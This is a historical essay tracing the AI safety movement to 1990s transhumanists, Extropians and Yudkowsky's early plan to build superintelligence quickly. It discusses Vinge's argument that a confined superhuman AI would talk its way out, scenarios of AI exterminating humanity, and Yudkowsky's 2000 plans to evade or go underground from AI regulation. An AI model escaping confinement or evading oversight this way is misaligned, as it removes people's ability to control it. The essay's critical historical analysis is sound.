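# The Transhumanist and Pro-AGI Origins of the AI Safety Movement

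## Transhumanists, Extropians and Singularitarians before AI safety

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Its members range from engineers who study how to keep AI systems under control to people who want governments to ban the most powerful systems. Several of its first organisers came from small circles of technological optimists in the 1990s, and some had wanted to build a machine more intelligent than any human as soon as they could.

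The AI safety movement is now accused of opposing technology, which fits badly with its origins. In a lecture on 15 September 2025, the investor Peter Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example, according to recordings that SpaceDaily described. As Gizmodo pointed out, Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In *LIST*, the announcement of a new mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) had appealed to people who wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence "as fast as possible". The early organisers may have turned against technology, or they may have changed their minds about one technology and kept the rest of their hopes. Which of these happened affects how one should read the present calls for a ban, and the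 answer depends first on what these people believed before any of them worked on safety.

Three terms recur throughout. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. For superintelligence, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Many of the early writers expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, so they often worried about both at once.

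### Turing, Wiener and Good

Warnings about machine intelligence are older than the transhumanist groups, and some came from people with no interest in a posthuman future. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) described a machine that would learn from experience under a schoolmaster, with two keys representing pleasure and pain. Turing expected such machines to overtake human beings soon after they began to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing proposed nothing to prevent this. Historians still disagree about how much of the talk was satire, partly aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs, so it is better evidence that Turing saw the possibility than that he dreaded it.

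In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed checkers programs that adjusted their strategy based on past games. After ten to twenty hours of play, they could beat the people who had written them. Wiener argued that people could in principle understand what such a machine was doing, but perhaps only long after it was too late to switch it off. He imagined a learning machine that had trained on a war game and was put in charge of nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the nation was destroyed. Anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt therefore had to check beforehand that its built-in goal was what people truly wanted and not a "colorful imitation" of it. Much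 later work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, starts from the same problem. Wiener also called it naive to assume that people do better the faster they rush to use new powers.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that transhumanists later took up. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to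 make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, machines could keep getting better for a long time without anything like an explosion. The argument also does not show that the machine would be docile. Good knew this, as he had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

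Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the "survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Decades before the Singularity Institute, Good believed both that the machine could exterminate everyone and that humanity should hurry to build it, a combination that now looks strange. He seems to have abandoned the second view. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, as quoted on a Roanoke College course page, Good decided late in life that "extinction" should replace "survival" in that opening sentence.

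### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put a date on Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. So that readers would not keep pushing the date back, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took the word "singularity" from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating technology, but gave it a narrower meaning. Vinge considered the creation of minds greater than human ones essential to the singularity, and thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working after it.

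Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. A computer might achieve it alone, or a large network might achieve it together with its users. A person might become so closely joined to a computer that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building an artificial intelligence from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest design problems. He urged researchers to take amplification more seriously, though he did not want AI funding cut.

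Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He thought a superhuman machine would escape even if it were locked in a room and could communicate only through a narrow channel. He asked the reader to imagine being that prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, some piece of "helpful advice" would surely get the prisoner out. He also doubted that building strict rules into the machine's mind would work, because the rules would make it less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines without them. He considered physical extinction a possible result, though perhaps not the most frightening one.

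Vinge nevertheless thought that nobody could prevent it. He argued that because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His objection was that a ban would not work. He did not say that a ban would be wrong, and he admitted that he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Anyone who came to think that governments could enforce a ban on everybody at once could therefore accept his whole account of the danger and still reject his conclusion about laws.

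### The Extropians

The Extropians were a libertarian and strongly pro-technology branch of transhumanism, and they objected to laws more fundamentally than Vinge did. Their founder, Max More, was an Englishman in California who had changed his surname from O'Connor. The Observer (1995) described the new name as a first step towards self-transformation, and reported that the Extropians had their own T-shirts and a special handshake. In autumn 1988 More and Tom Morrow started a journal, *Extropy*, and printed fifty copies of the first issue, according to *The Subculture*, a chapter from a book on the prehistory of Bitcoin. More founded the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. Its conferences, held from 1994, were the first explicitly transhumanist ones, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010).

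More used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to mean a measure of intelligence, vitality, opportunity and growth, among other things. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out a programme for increasing it. Extropians wanted an unlimited lifespan, and supported research on ageing along with stopgaps such as freezing the dead in the hope of later revival. They wanted greater intelligence, through drugs, computers and eventually direct links between brain and machine. They expected people to settle space, and some hoped to move their minds out of biological bodies. Artificial intelligence was one item in the programme's long list of welcome technologies, between electronic communications and neuroscience. More mentioned the Singularity once, as something that "some of us" expected, and left it out of the corresponding paragraph two years later.

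The Extropians' main opponents were people who predicted that the world would run out of food and resources, and the Extropians were not, as a group, an AI movement. Robert Munafo's *Extropianism* (2025), a sympathiser's personal page, presents their outlook as a response to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, whose forecasts of mass famine failed because they had not allowed for technical progress. More wrote in the same spirit against an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that "hallucinates catastrophe". A person who had absorbed this outlook would start out suspicious of any prediction that a new technology was about to kill everyone. That makes it harder to attribute the later conversions to temperament, though it does not show that the converts were right.

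More's view of regulation followed from his view of the individual. He rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole". Extropians wanted to judge the risks of self-experimentation for themselves, and would "vigorously resist" a state that imposed its own judgment of what was safe and effective. He argued that no group of experts could understand a whole economy well enough to direct it, and that market prices carried more information than any planner could gather.

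Much of this concerns risks that people take with their own bodies, such as swallowing an untested drug, whereas a superintelligent machine that escapes control may kill people who never agreed to its construction. On a strict reading, More's rule against coercion forbids banning the machine as much as it forbids banning the drug. A libertarian could reply that exposing one's neighbours to a serious risk of death is itself a kind of coercion, which the law may stop. More did not discuss the case of an escaped machine in 1996, but he did write that Extropians favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and, in the same sentence, that they would not stifle evolutionary advancement.

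Extropian politics also softened over time. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) replaced the 1996 principle of "Spontaneous Order", which had praised the free market, with "Open Society". He wrote that Extropians did not attach themselves to any particular laws or economic structures, though he still opposed coercive central control by self-appointed experts.

### A small list with well-known readers

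Most Extropian discussion took place by email, and some subscribers to the institute's mailing list later became prominent in different fields. Wikipedia's article on Extropianism, which doc.surf reproduces, names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It also names Julian Assange, who founded WikiLeaks, and Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, whose work prepared the way for Bitcoin. Subscribers did not necessarily accept More's principles. Membership can hardly explain a later fear of AI either, since Kurzweil read the same list and, as Burden notes, remained far more confident that people could control human-level AI.

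The group was talkative but never large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes its author's archive of about 130,000 messages, which grew to some 256,000 after a later archive was added. Traffic varied, and list statistics forwarded by James Wilson (1994) show that subscribers posted only 24 messages between 23 May and 3 June of that year. The institute seems to have depended partly on paying members, since More (1997) announced membership rates to the list in *Extropy Institute information*. Its board closed it in 2006, saying that its mission was "essentially completed".

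Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded a second transhumanist organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, in 1998, hoping to give transhumanism academic standing and free it from any one political creed. Its founding declaration said it would be tragic if needless prohibition denied people the benefits of new technology, or if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war that advanced technology made possible. More had written mostly about over-regulation, whereas the declaration also presented extinction as something transhumanists should fear. The association later took the name Humanity+. Its *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* credits More's principles as the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism.

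Yudkowsky's circle also broke away from the Extropians, to work on bringing about a Singularity. The Extropian Mark Plus had coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity, but by 1999 Yudkowsky was using it for people who meant to bring one about. He called the Extropian list the parent of his own, which he started after complaints that the older list had too many poor posts, too little talk of what to do now, and no participants with the resources to do anything. The new list was for specific projects, and he hoped to attract AI researchers and internet millionaires. Its rules left several subjects to the Extropians, including ethics and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle".

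## The original position: build superintelligence as fast as possible

On 1 January 2000, aged twenty, Yudkowsky published two documents. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) argued that people should want a greater-than-human intelligence and work to create one. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explained how to do it in ten years. He later rejected much of both, but they remain the fullest statement of his original position.

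Yudkowsky had been writing on the subject since he was seventeen. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996 and his first design for a superhuman AI, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to 1998. In 1999 he started the mailing list and vetted every applicant, but he adjusted his standards to what the Singularitarians needed. They had plenty of smart people and little money, so he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Timelines and the list's charter both give the launch date as 11 March, but this looks like a mistake. The announcement was sent on 5 April and gave the date as 11 April, which was a Sunday, the same day of the week as in the charter.

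The surviving copies of the two documents include later revisions, which are not marked. Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* on 19 April 2001 and the *Plan* six days later. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the email that announced the *Plan*, partly shows what the original contained. It gives the 2010 target and a table of contents, which already includes the sections on opposition, on a Singularity Institute and on what to do if nanotechnology came first. The *Principles* refer in three places to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence designed so that its goals reliably benefit humanity. He probably added those references later, since Timelines dates the first draft of his long treatment of Friendly AI to 18 April 2001, the day before the revision.

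### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky, like Vinge, used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The *Plan* proposed to achieve this with a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the gains from each redesign to make the next.

He thought that no single team had the resources to write such a program from scratch, so he planned to start with ordinary software. A new programming language, Flare, would make complicated programs easier to write. An open-source AI system called Aicore would help programmers find bugs and cut the cost of software, which would lead companies to adopt it. He modeled Aicore on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to circuit design. The industry that grew up around Aicore would supply volunteers,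 improvements and computing power for later versions. Eventually, a research project could build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky set the target at 2010 and thought 2005 preferable. These were deadlines rather than forecasts, and he set them because of nanotechnology as Drexler had described it, which would build things atom by atom and could destroy everyone if used militarily. If progress continued at its current rate and nobody intervened, he expected AI around 2020 and gave nanotechnology at least an even chance of arriving by 2010. AI therefore had to arrive about ten years sooner. He expected uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040 and thought it much harder to speed up. Unlike Vinge, he judged AI easier than amplifying human intelligence, and he thought only AI could arrive before nanotechnology.

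Yudkowsky explained the method behind this choice in an appendix. The method is to list the possible futures, assign each a value, estimate how probable each would be after a given action, and pick the action with the highest total of probability times value. His example compares two actions. The first gives a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of a Singularity, and the second gives 20 and 45 per cent. He did not assign values, but the result depends on them. If a Singularity counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the first action wins by 0.50 to 0.45. If the war counts as −1, the second wins by 0.25 to 0.20. The method itself has no bias towards speed, since the choice changes with the values. He said that he never did the arithmetic himself and only used rules of thumb he had drawn from the method.

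Yudkowsky wanted speed because he expected that, without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. He concluded that humanity was in no position to "be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". Some of his readers preferred uploading because they thought minds that began as human might turn out nicer than AIs. Yudkowsky doubted that the origin made any difference. Even if it did, he argued, sabotaging AI work would only make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanotechnological war more likely.

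This reasoning holds if almost every other path leads to extinction, because even a poorly understood machine may then be the best bet available. But the evidence for that premise was thin, as Yudkowsky half admitted. He wrote that he found it hard to visualise how the descent into chaos would go, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would take. He relied on a few essays that had convinced him, and on the idea that nanoweapons lack the built-in limits that discourage the use of nuclear weapons. By 2010 neither nanoweapons nor the seed AI had appeared, and the Institute had cancelled Flare in 2003.

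He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. In that case, the priority was to get some people into self-sufficient space stations before anyone could build the weapons. He wanted to store AI research somewhere that might survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia, so that the next civilisation could do better. He wrote that the survival of the species mattered more than that of any individual, himself included. This is recognisably the concern with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) that the AI safety movement later organised around, but in 2000 he treated it as a reason to build AI sooner.

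### Donors, publicity and governments

The *Plan* called for a nonprofit Singularity Institute to pay for the work. Yudkowsky had already asked in September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had incorporated and found their first funders. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to begin, with one programmer on Flare and himself on Aicore. With somewhere between a hundred million and a billion dollars, he thought, the Institute should certainly reach the Singularity. The money would come mostly from rich individuals in Silicon Valley and from foundations. He ruled out venture capital because investors would want a proprietary product and a profit, whereas "we're trying to bring about the end of the human condition". In the *Principles*, the conditions he wanted to end include pain, poverty,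 tyranny and death.

Yudkowsky expected many people to object, and wanted as few of them as possible to notice in time. The safest path he described required "no interference from politicians" and supercomputer vendors who either believed in the project or turned "a blind eye" when the day came. He doubted that the project would go unnoticed for long, because the idea was too striking to stay within a small circle. He thought it was acceptable to tell readers about the hopes before the dangers, but unethical to let them grow attached to the hopes and then use that attachment to convince them that there were no dangers.

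The *Plan* said that if governments tried to regulate AI, Singularitarians should oppose the rules and, if that failed, evade them. It suggested keeping copies of all materials in several countries. If the law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If there were a complete ban, the project could switch to anonymous, distributed development, with programmers sending in encrypted code. "In short, we may need to go underground," he wrote. He had already dropped an earlier plan to run the final program across the internet, mainly because such a public project would invite regulation.

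These were contingency plans. Yudkowsky thought an enforceable American ban on AI research was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and he did not ask anyone to prepare to disappear. But he intended to go ahead, whether or not the public or its governments agreed, with a project that would decide everyone's future. Anyone who now wants governments to stop such projects has to plan for developers who think the way he did.

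### Why he thought delay was wrong

The *Principles* required a Singularitarian to want a greater-than-human intelligence and to work towards creating one. Yudkowsky also excluded anyone who wanted a private Singularity. He used the term "posthumanist" for a person who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everybody else behind. Singularitarians could hold almost any view of what would follow, provided they were willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity.

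He himself hoped for endless life and growth for every human being, which he called Apotheosis. "Every day, 150,000 humans die," he wrote, and he took comfort in working to stop it. People often attach this figure to his argument against delay, but he made that argument under a different principle, Solidarity, and mentioned only old age there. He argued that leaving the question to a later generation "would not alter the fundamental options" facing the species and would condemn many living people to die before it was answered. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to go on living.

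At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year, a little under one per cent of the six billion alive in 2000. Suppose that a superintelligence would save all of those six billion if it went well and kill all of them if it went badly. Counting only those people, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of disaster by more than about one percentage point, provided no other catastrophe killed them in the meantime. The daily deaths therefore justify rushing only if waiting would barely reduce the risk, which Yudkowsky believed for two reasons.

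Yudkowsky gave two reasons against delaying superintelligence. First, he argued that if humanity lasted another thousand years, somebody would build an AI or enhance a human brain whatever safeguards were in place. Someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience", and concluded that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". Second, he argued that slowing the technology down would require coercion, which would drive the work into secrecy, probably into the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

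The weak point is the word "can". A superintelligence with no conscience is itself a superweapon, so getting one first would be no improvement. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility elsewhere in the *Principles*, where he says that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people, who would then be "broken up into spare atoms". He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be super-ethical. By the 2001 revision he still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human being. If the machine's conscience depends on how its makers design it, extra years of design work might change the options a great deal, and the claim that delay is pointless fails.

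### The "Shiva-Singularity"

After arguing against delay in the *Principles*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to suppose that "we somehow knew for a fact" that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including him and the other Singularitarians. This "Shiva-Singularity", he writes, "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". He considers dying in creating something better much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He ranks this outcome well below Apotheosis, and adds that the best available action need not be a good one. He recommends thinking about the possibility openly because that would make it less frightening.

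The passage is hypothetical. Yudkowsky had just argued that the species could not continue forever with human-level minds, so his comparison assumes that everyone dies anyway. He did not predict extermination, and he plainly preferred the future in which his grandparents lived. Quoting the sentence as a statement of what he wanted leaves out both the hypothetical and this preference.

The statement fits the rest of Yudkowsky's thinking at the time. He suggested that if superintelligences did take people apart, "perhaps" they would be right to do so, and that people would agree if they understood the issues. The *Plan* defines failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System and so prevents the Singularity for good. On a literal reading, a machine that killed everyone and carried on thinking would not meet that definition. Yudkowsky added, however, that most Singularitarians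 wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible and would count billions of deaths in a war as at least a partial failure. He therefore allowed that a world with a superintelligence and no people might be worth creating. The surviving copy does not show whether he wrote this in January 2000 or in the following year's revision.

### Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would lead to a short global war, yet he opposed any attempt to ban or regulate it. He explained why under the principle of Nonsuppression. He wrote that transhumanists came out of a libertarian tradition that despised Luddites, but that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument", so he offered four arguments instead. In two of them, he argued that suppression endangers the people who attempt it.

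Yudkowsky took the first from the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. He had seen people argue that a transhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity, and he reasoned that for every person who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another who loved nanotechnology and feared AI. If each camp sabotaged the other, both would lose, and organisations with less foresight would decide the outcome. This argument for a truce works only while each side can hurt the other and both have more to lose from fighting than from the technology they fear. A transhumanist who came to think that AI would kill everyone would gain nothing by promising to leave it alone.

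The pragmatic argument was that bans do not work. If the Western democracies slowed nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorist groups would develop it instead, just as refusing to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War could have handed victory to Hitler. Yudkowsky accepted controls on the spread of a dangerous technology that somebody already had, such as nuclear weapons, but thought it suicidal to suppress such a technology's development. The argument is close to Vinge's, and it depends on how many countries would join a ban and whether anyone could detect cheating, both of which could change. A ban is easier to enforce on a technology that needs huge, visible factories than on one that needs a laptop, and advocates of an international AI ban today have to show that AI is the first kind.

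He also feared that technophobia would spread, comparing this to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. A politician who had learned to fear nanotechnology would go on to fear AI and brain-computer interfaces. He warned that pushing for the "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would lead to a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". His objection combines a prediction that lawmakers will not stop at one technology with a judgment that regulating the others would be bad. Someone who later decided that AI did need regulating could drop that judgment about AI and keep the prediction, since a panic about AI might still spread to medicine or biotechnology.

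The ethical argument depends least on circumstances. Yudkowsky wrote that people with evolved emotions cannot trust themselves to steer the future without certain safeguards, and that he could not presume to know better than the transhumanists developing the "dangerous" technologies. He compared steering by suppressing technologies to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". For all he knew, AI hardware might depend on nanotechnology research. A treaty or detection system would not resolve this objection, because it concerns the judgment of whoever decides on the ban. But the objection also applies to builders, since anyone who cannot trust himself to stop a technology on humanity's behalf has at least as much reason to doubt himself when he proposes to build, also on its behalf, a machine that will determine its future.

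The principle only ruled out starting the coercion, so Singularitarians could still oppose a project that had moved against them, and they could always try to convert a rival by argument. Yudkowsky listed it among the "descriptive" principles, which he thought were mostly true of the community but did not define a Singularitarian. Under his definition, a person could therefore reject the principle, and even support a ban on some technology, and still be a Singularitarian.

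### What the Singularity Institute was founded to do

An old copy of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the name the Institute took in 2013) says that Yudkowsky founded it "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence" and that it turned to the risks of AI in 2005. Others describe it as an organisation for building a Friendly AI. The records partly support both accounts.

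The *Plan*'s proposal for an open-source system and a new AI industry was the closest thing to a scheme for accelerating AI as a whole, but Yudkowsky had largely given it up by the time the Institute existed. In May 2000, in another email headed *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) released a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" and announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. The new design persuaded him that a seed AI might take far fewer resources than he had thought. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel incorporated the Institute on 27 July. In a note he later added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI industry might now be unnecessary, that the Institute did not intend to work in the open, and that a private research team would design the seed AI. The founders wanted to build their own AI quickly, but they no longer aimed to speed up everyone else's research.

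The Institute's plainest early statement of purpose dates from five weeks after its founding. In *Re*, an email of 3 September, Atkins (2000) quoted Yudkowsky's reply to Natasha Vita-More, who had asked whether the Institute would study the coming Singularity and find ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky had answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that time was valuable. Atkins pointed out that someone else was already handling conferences and studies. Neither Atkins nor Yudkowsky mentioned Friendliness, though a short email can hardly prove that they had not thought of it.

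The word "Friendly" does appear in the Institute's tax return for 2000, which, as Timelines quotes it, gives the organisation's main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But a return describes a year that has already ended, so this one probably dates from 2001 and doesn't prove that the aim was there from the start. The first draft of the Friendly AI design dates from April 2001, and the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), from 15 June. A document of that length takes months to write, so the idea must be somewhat older than the draft. Most likely, the founders set out in July 2000 to build a superintelligence, and making it Friendly became part of the stated aim within the following year, well before 2005.

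The old aim remained alongside the new one. The purpose stated in the tax returns, which began with the word "Create", stayed the same until 2007. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide for transhumanists written after Friendly AI had entered the discussion, Gordon Worley conceded that the Singularity currently had a high chance of going wrong. He expected the risk to fall within a few years, because the research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer. He warned readers not to take this as an argument for delay, since an early Singularity would save millions of lives, and he asked anyone who was frightened to work on safer versions of the technology rather than block it.

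## Why Yudkowsky stopped trying to build it

Yudkowsky gave up his plan in late 2002, when he concluded that the AI he had wanted to build would have killed everyone. The fullest account of how he reached that conclusion is his own, in a series of essays from 2008. The introduction to the collected essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, describes them as an illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief", and he tells the story as a warning, with his younger selves as characters called Eliezer1997 or Eliezer2001. He also admits, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, that he does not know what order the events happened in, "let alone what year", that people who were present had already corrected him once, and that he cannot stand to read his old writing. Some of his surviving emails support most of the story but not all of it.

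### The nanotechnology debate

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky dates his first doubts to 1997 or 1998, during an argument about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons. Some of his fellow enthusiasts thought defence would be easy and talked of unassailable walls made of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attackers had held the advantage since 1945, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they could observe and control every bit. Until then he had thought that only individual lives were at risk, but by the end of the argument he had noticed that intelligent life might not survive.

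The emails support this and point to the earlier year. On 28 August 1997, Yudkowsky (1997) was arguing with the transhumanist Anders Sandberg about "black goo", tiny machines designed to destroy. Six days later, another subscriber asked who would win if billions of people who wanted to live had to defend themselves against one who wanted to kill. "The one that wants to kill," Yudkowsky replied. He had decided that nanotechnology favoured the attacker, though he wrote in the same message that widespread nanotechnology would be wonderful if people could manage it.

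Yudkowsky still wanted to build AI for the good it would do, but now he also wanted it to arrive before the weapons. In September 1998 he told the list that sooner or later some generation would have to choose "between Singularity and extinction", and asked why anyone should put it off. By January 1999 he expected the first uses of nanotechnology to be entirely destructive. In the 2008 essay he says that he had missed the danger because he was too attached to the benefits, and that he then failed to recheck the other conclusions he had reached in the same frame of mind.

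In March 1999 another subscriber pointed out the weakness of Yudkowsky's new justification for his plan. He objected that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated superintelligences, and compared the two threats to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". The subscriber favored a Singularity, but only one in which he personally became superintelligent. He preferred no Singularity to one that left him at the mercy of somebody else's machine.

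### Why he expected a superintelligence to be moral

Yudkowsky could dismiss this objection because he thought a superintelligence would be good. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he traces the belief to his parents, who answered his doubts about their religion by telling him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who said such things did not understand intelligence, and when somebody later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought the questioner was making the same mistake. He reasoned that his own ethics depended on his intelligence, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, so a much more intelligent being ought to have much better ethics. He had already given a similar explanation before writing the essays, in an email of 29 December 2004, where he blamed his parents and "a number of annoying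 other people" for his old mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

He also had an argument for building a superintelligence, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or life has no meaning and every outcome is worth the same. Let p be the probability that something matters, and D the improvement a superintelligence would make if it does. The expected gain from building one is then p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = pD, so the possibility that life is meaningless adds nothing to the sum. He took D to be positive because philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle what was right, and a superintelligence could settle it. When people warned that it would wipe out humanity, he reasoned that either this was right or nothing was, and if nothing was right, building it could not be wrong.

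Yudkowsky's mistake was to assign a value of zero to every outcome if no moral truth binds every possible mind. People who learned that there was no such truth would still not want to die. Suppose that D is 1, that p is 0.4, and that the machine kills everyone if there is no such truth, which counts as −1. The expected value of building it is then 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives 0.4. He explained in 2008 that he had confused an argument that would compel any mind with what human beings mean by "right".

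Yudkowsky says he does not trust his reconstruction of the argument, but he made a very similar one in emails from December 1998. On 4 December he took as a premise that nobody yet knew what the objective morality was. Bostrom suggested that if people now alive ought to survive into the new era, Singularitarians should consider this when deciding how hard to push. Yudkowsky (1998) disagreed, arguing that if their survival really was moral, superintelligences would be "bound by the same reasoning". If morality did not bind them, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way to find out except to try it.

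Bostrom answered that very intelligent people can be very wicked, and that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. He therefore wanted to build values in, which Yudkowsky called "exactly the wrong answer". Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good" and "right", so its designers could rely on its understanding and still choose its values. Yudkowsky did not fully accept Bostrom's objection about motivation until four years later.

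Philosophers now call Bostrom's position the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* disputes this, arguing that a machine that became generally intelligent would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and suffering is bad. But Bostrom questioned whether a machine that realised this would care. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, defends the thesis mostly by answering objections to it, and concludes that nobody can assume a superintelligence will have decent goals merely because it is intelligent. A builder doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle the question, because a serious chance that the thesis is true is enough to make a machine without carefully chosen goals a terrible gamble.

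### Friendly AI as a backup plan

When Yudkowsky began to work on safety, he was more worried about a conflict of interest than about danger. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he recalls realising in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Under his theory, respecting their wishes would not be particularly right in a meaningless world. But those people would have a motive to oppose his project and back a rival, and their opposition might prevent a good outcome if life did have meaning. He also thought of Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would presumably prefer to live. Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences, so he started to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI.

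The result was *Creating Friendly AI*, which treated benevolence as something engineers have to design. Yudkowsky argued that they could not rely on keeping the AI stupid or feeding it false beliefs, because such tricks would fail as it improved, and that they should assume they could not restrain it by force. They also could not give it a rule for every situation. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a Friendly traffic controller would start from that shared wish and use the facts to decide which side is safer. An ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong, and would redesign itself if somebody wrote a better book on Friendly AI.

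Yudkowsky considered an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and turns the whole Solar System into computers to do it. He argued that the story horrifies people because they can all tell that this behaviour is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how they can tell might need no crude restrictions. His political views had changed much less than his views on engineering. In the table of contents, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology) and a plus sign beside selective support.

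Yudkowsky later described this period more harshly than the book would suggest. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says he saw Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". In the book, he had written that failure could do unlimited harm and that the future of humanity was at stake. Both accounts may be true, because he also says he acknowledged the possibility of failure without believing in it emotionally. Nobody else can check what he believed, but his claim that he still wanted to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money is easier to confirm. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critique of his forecasting, quotes a 2001 prediction that the team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

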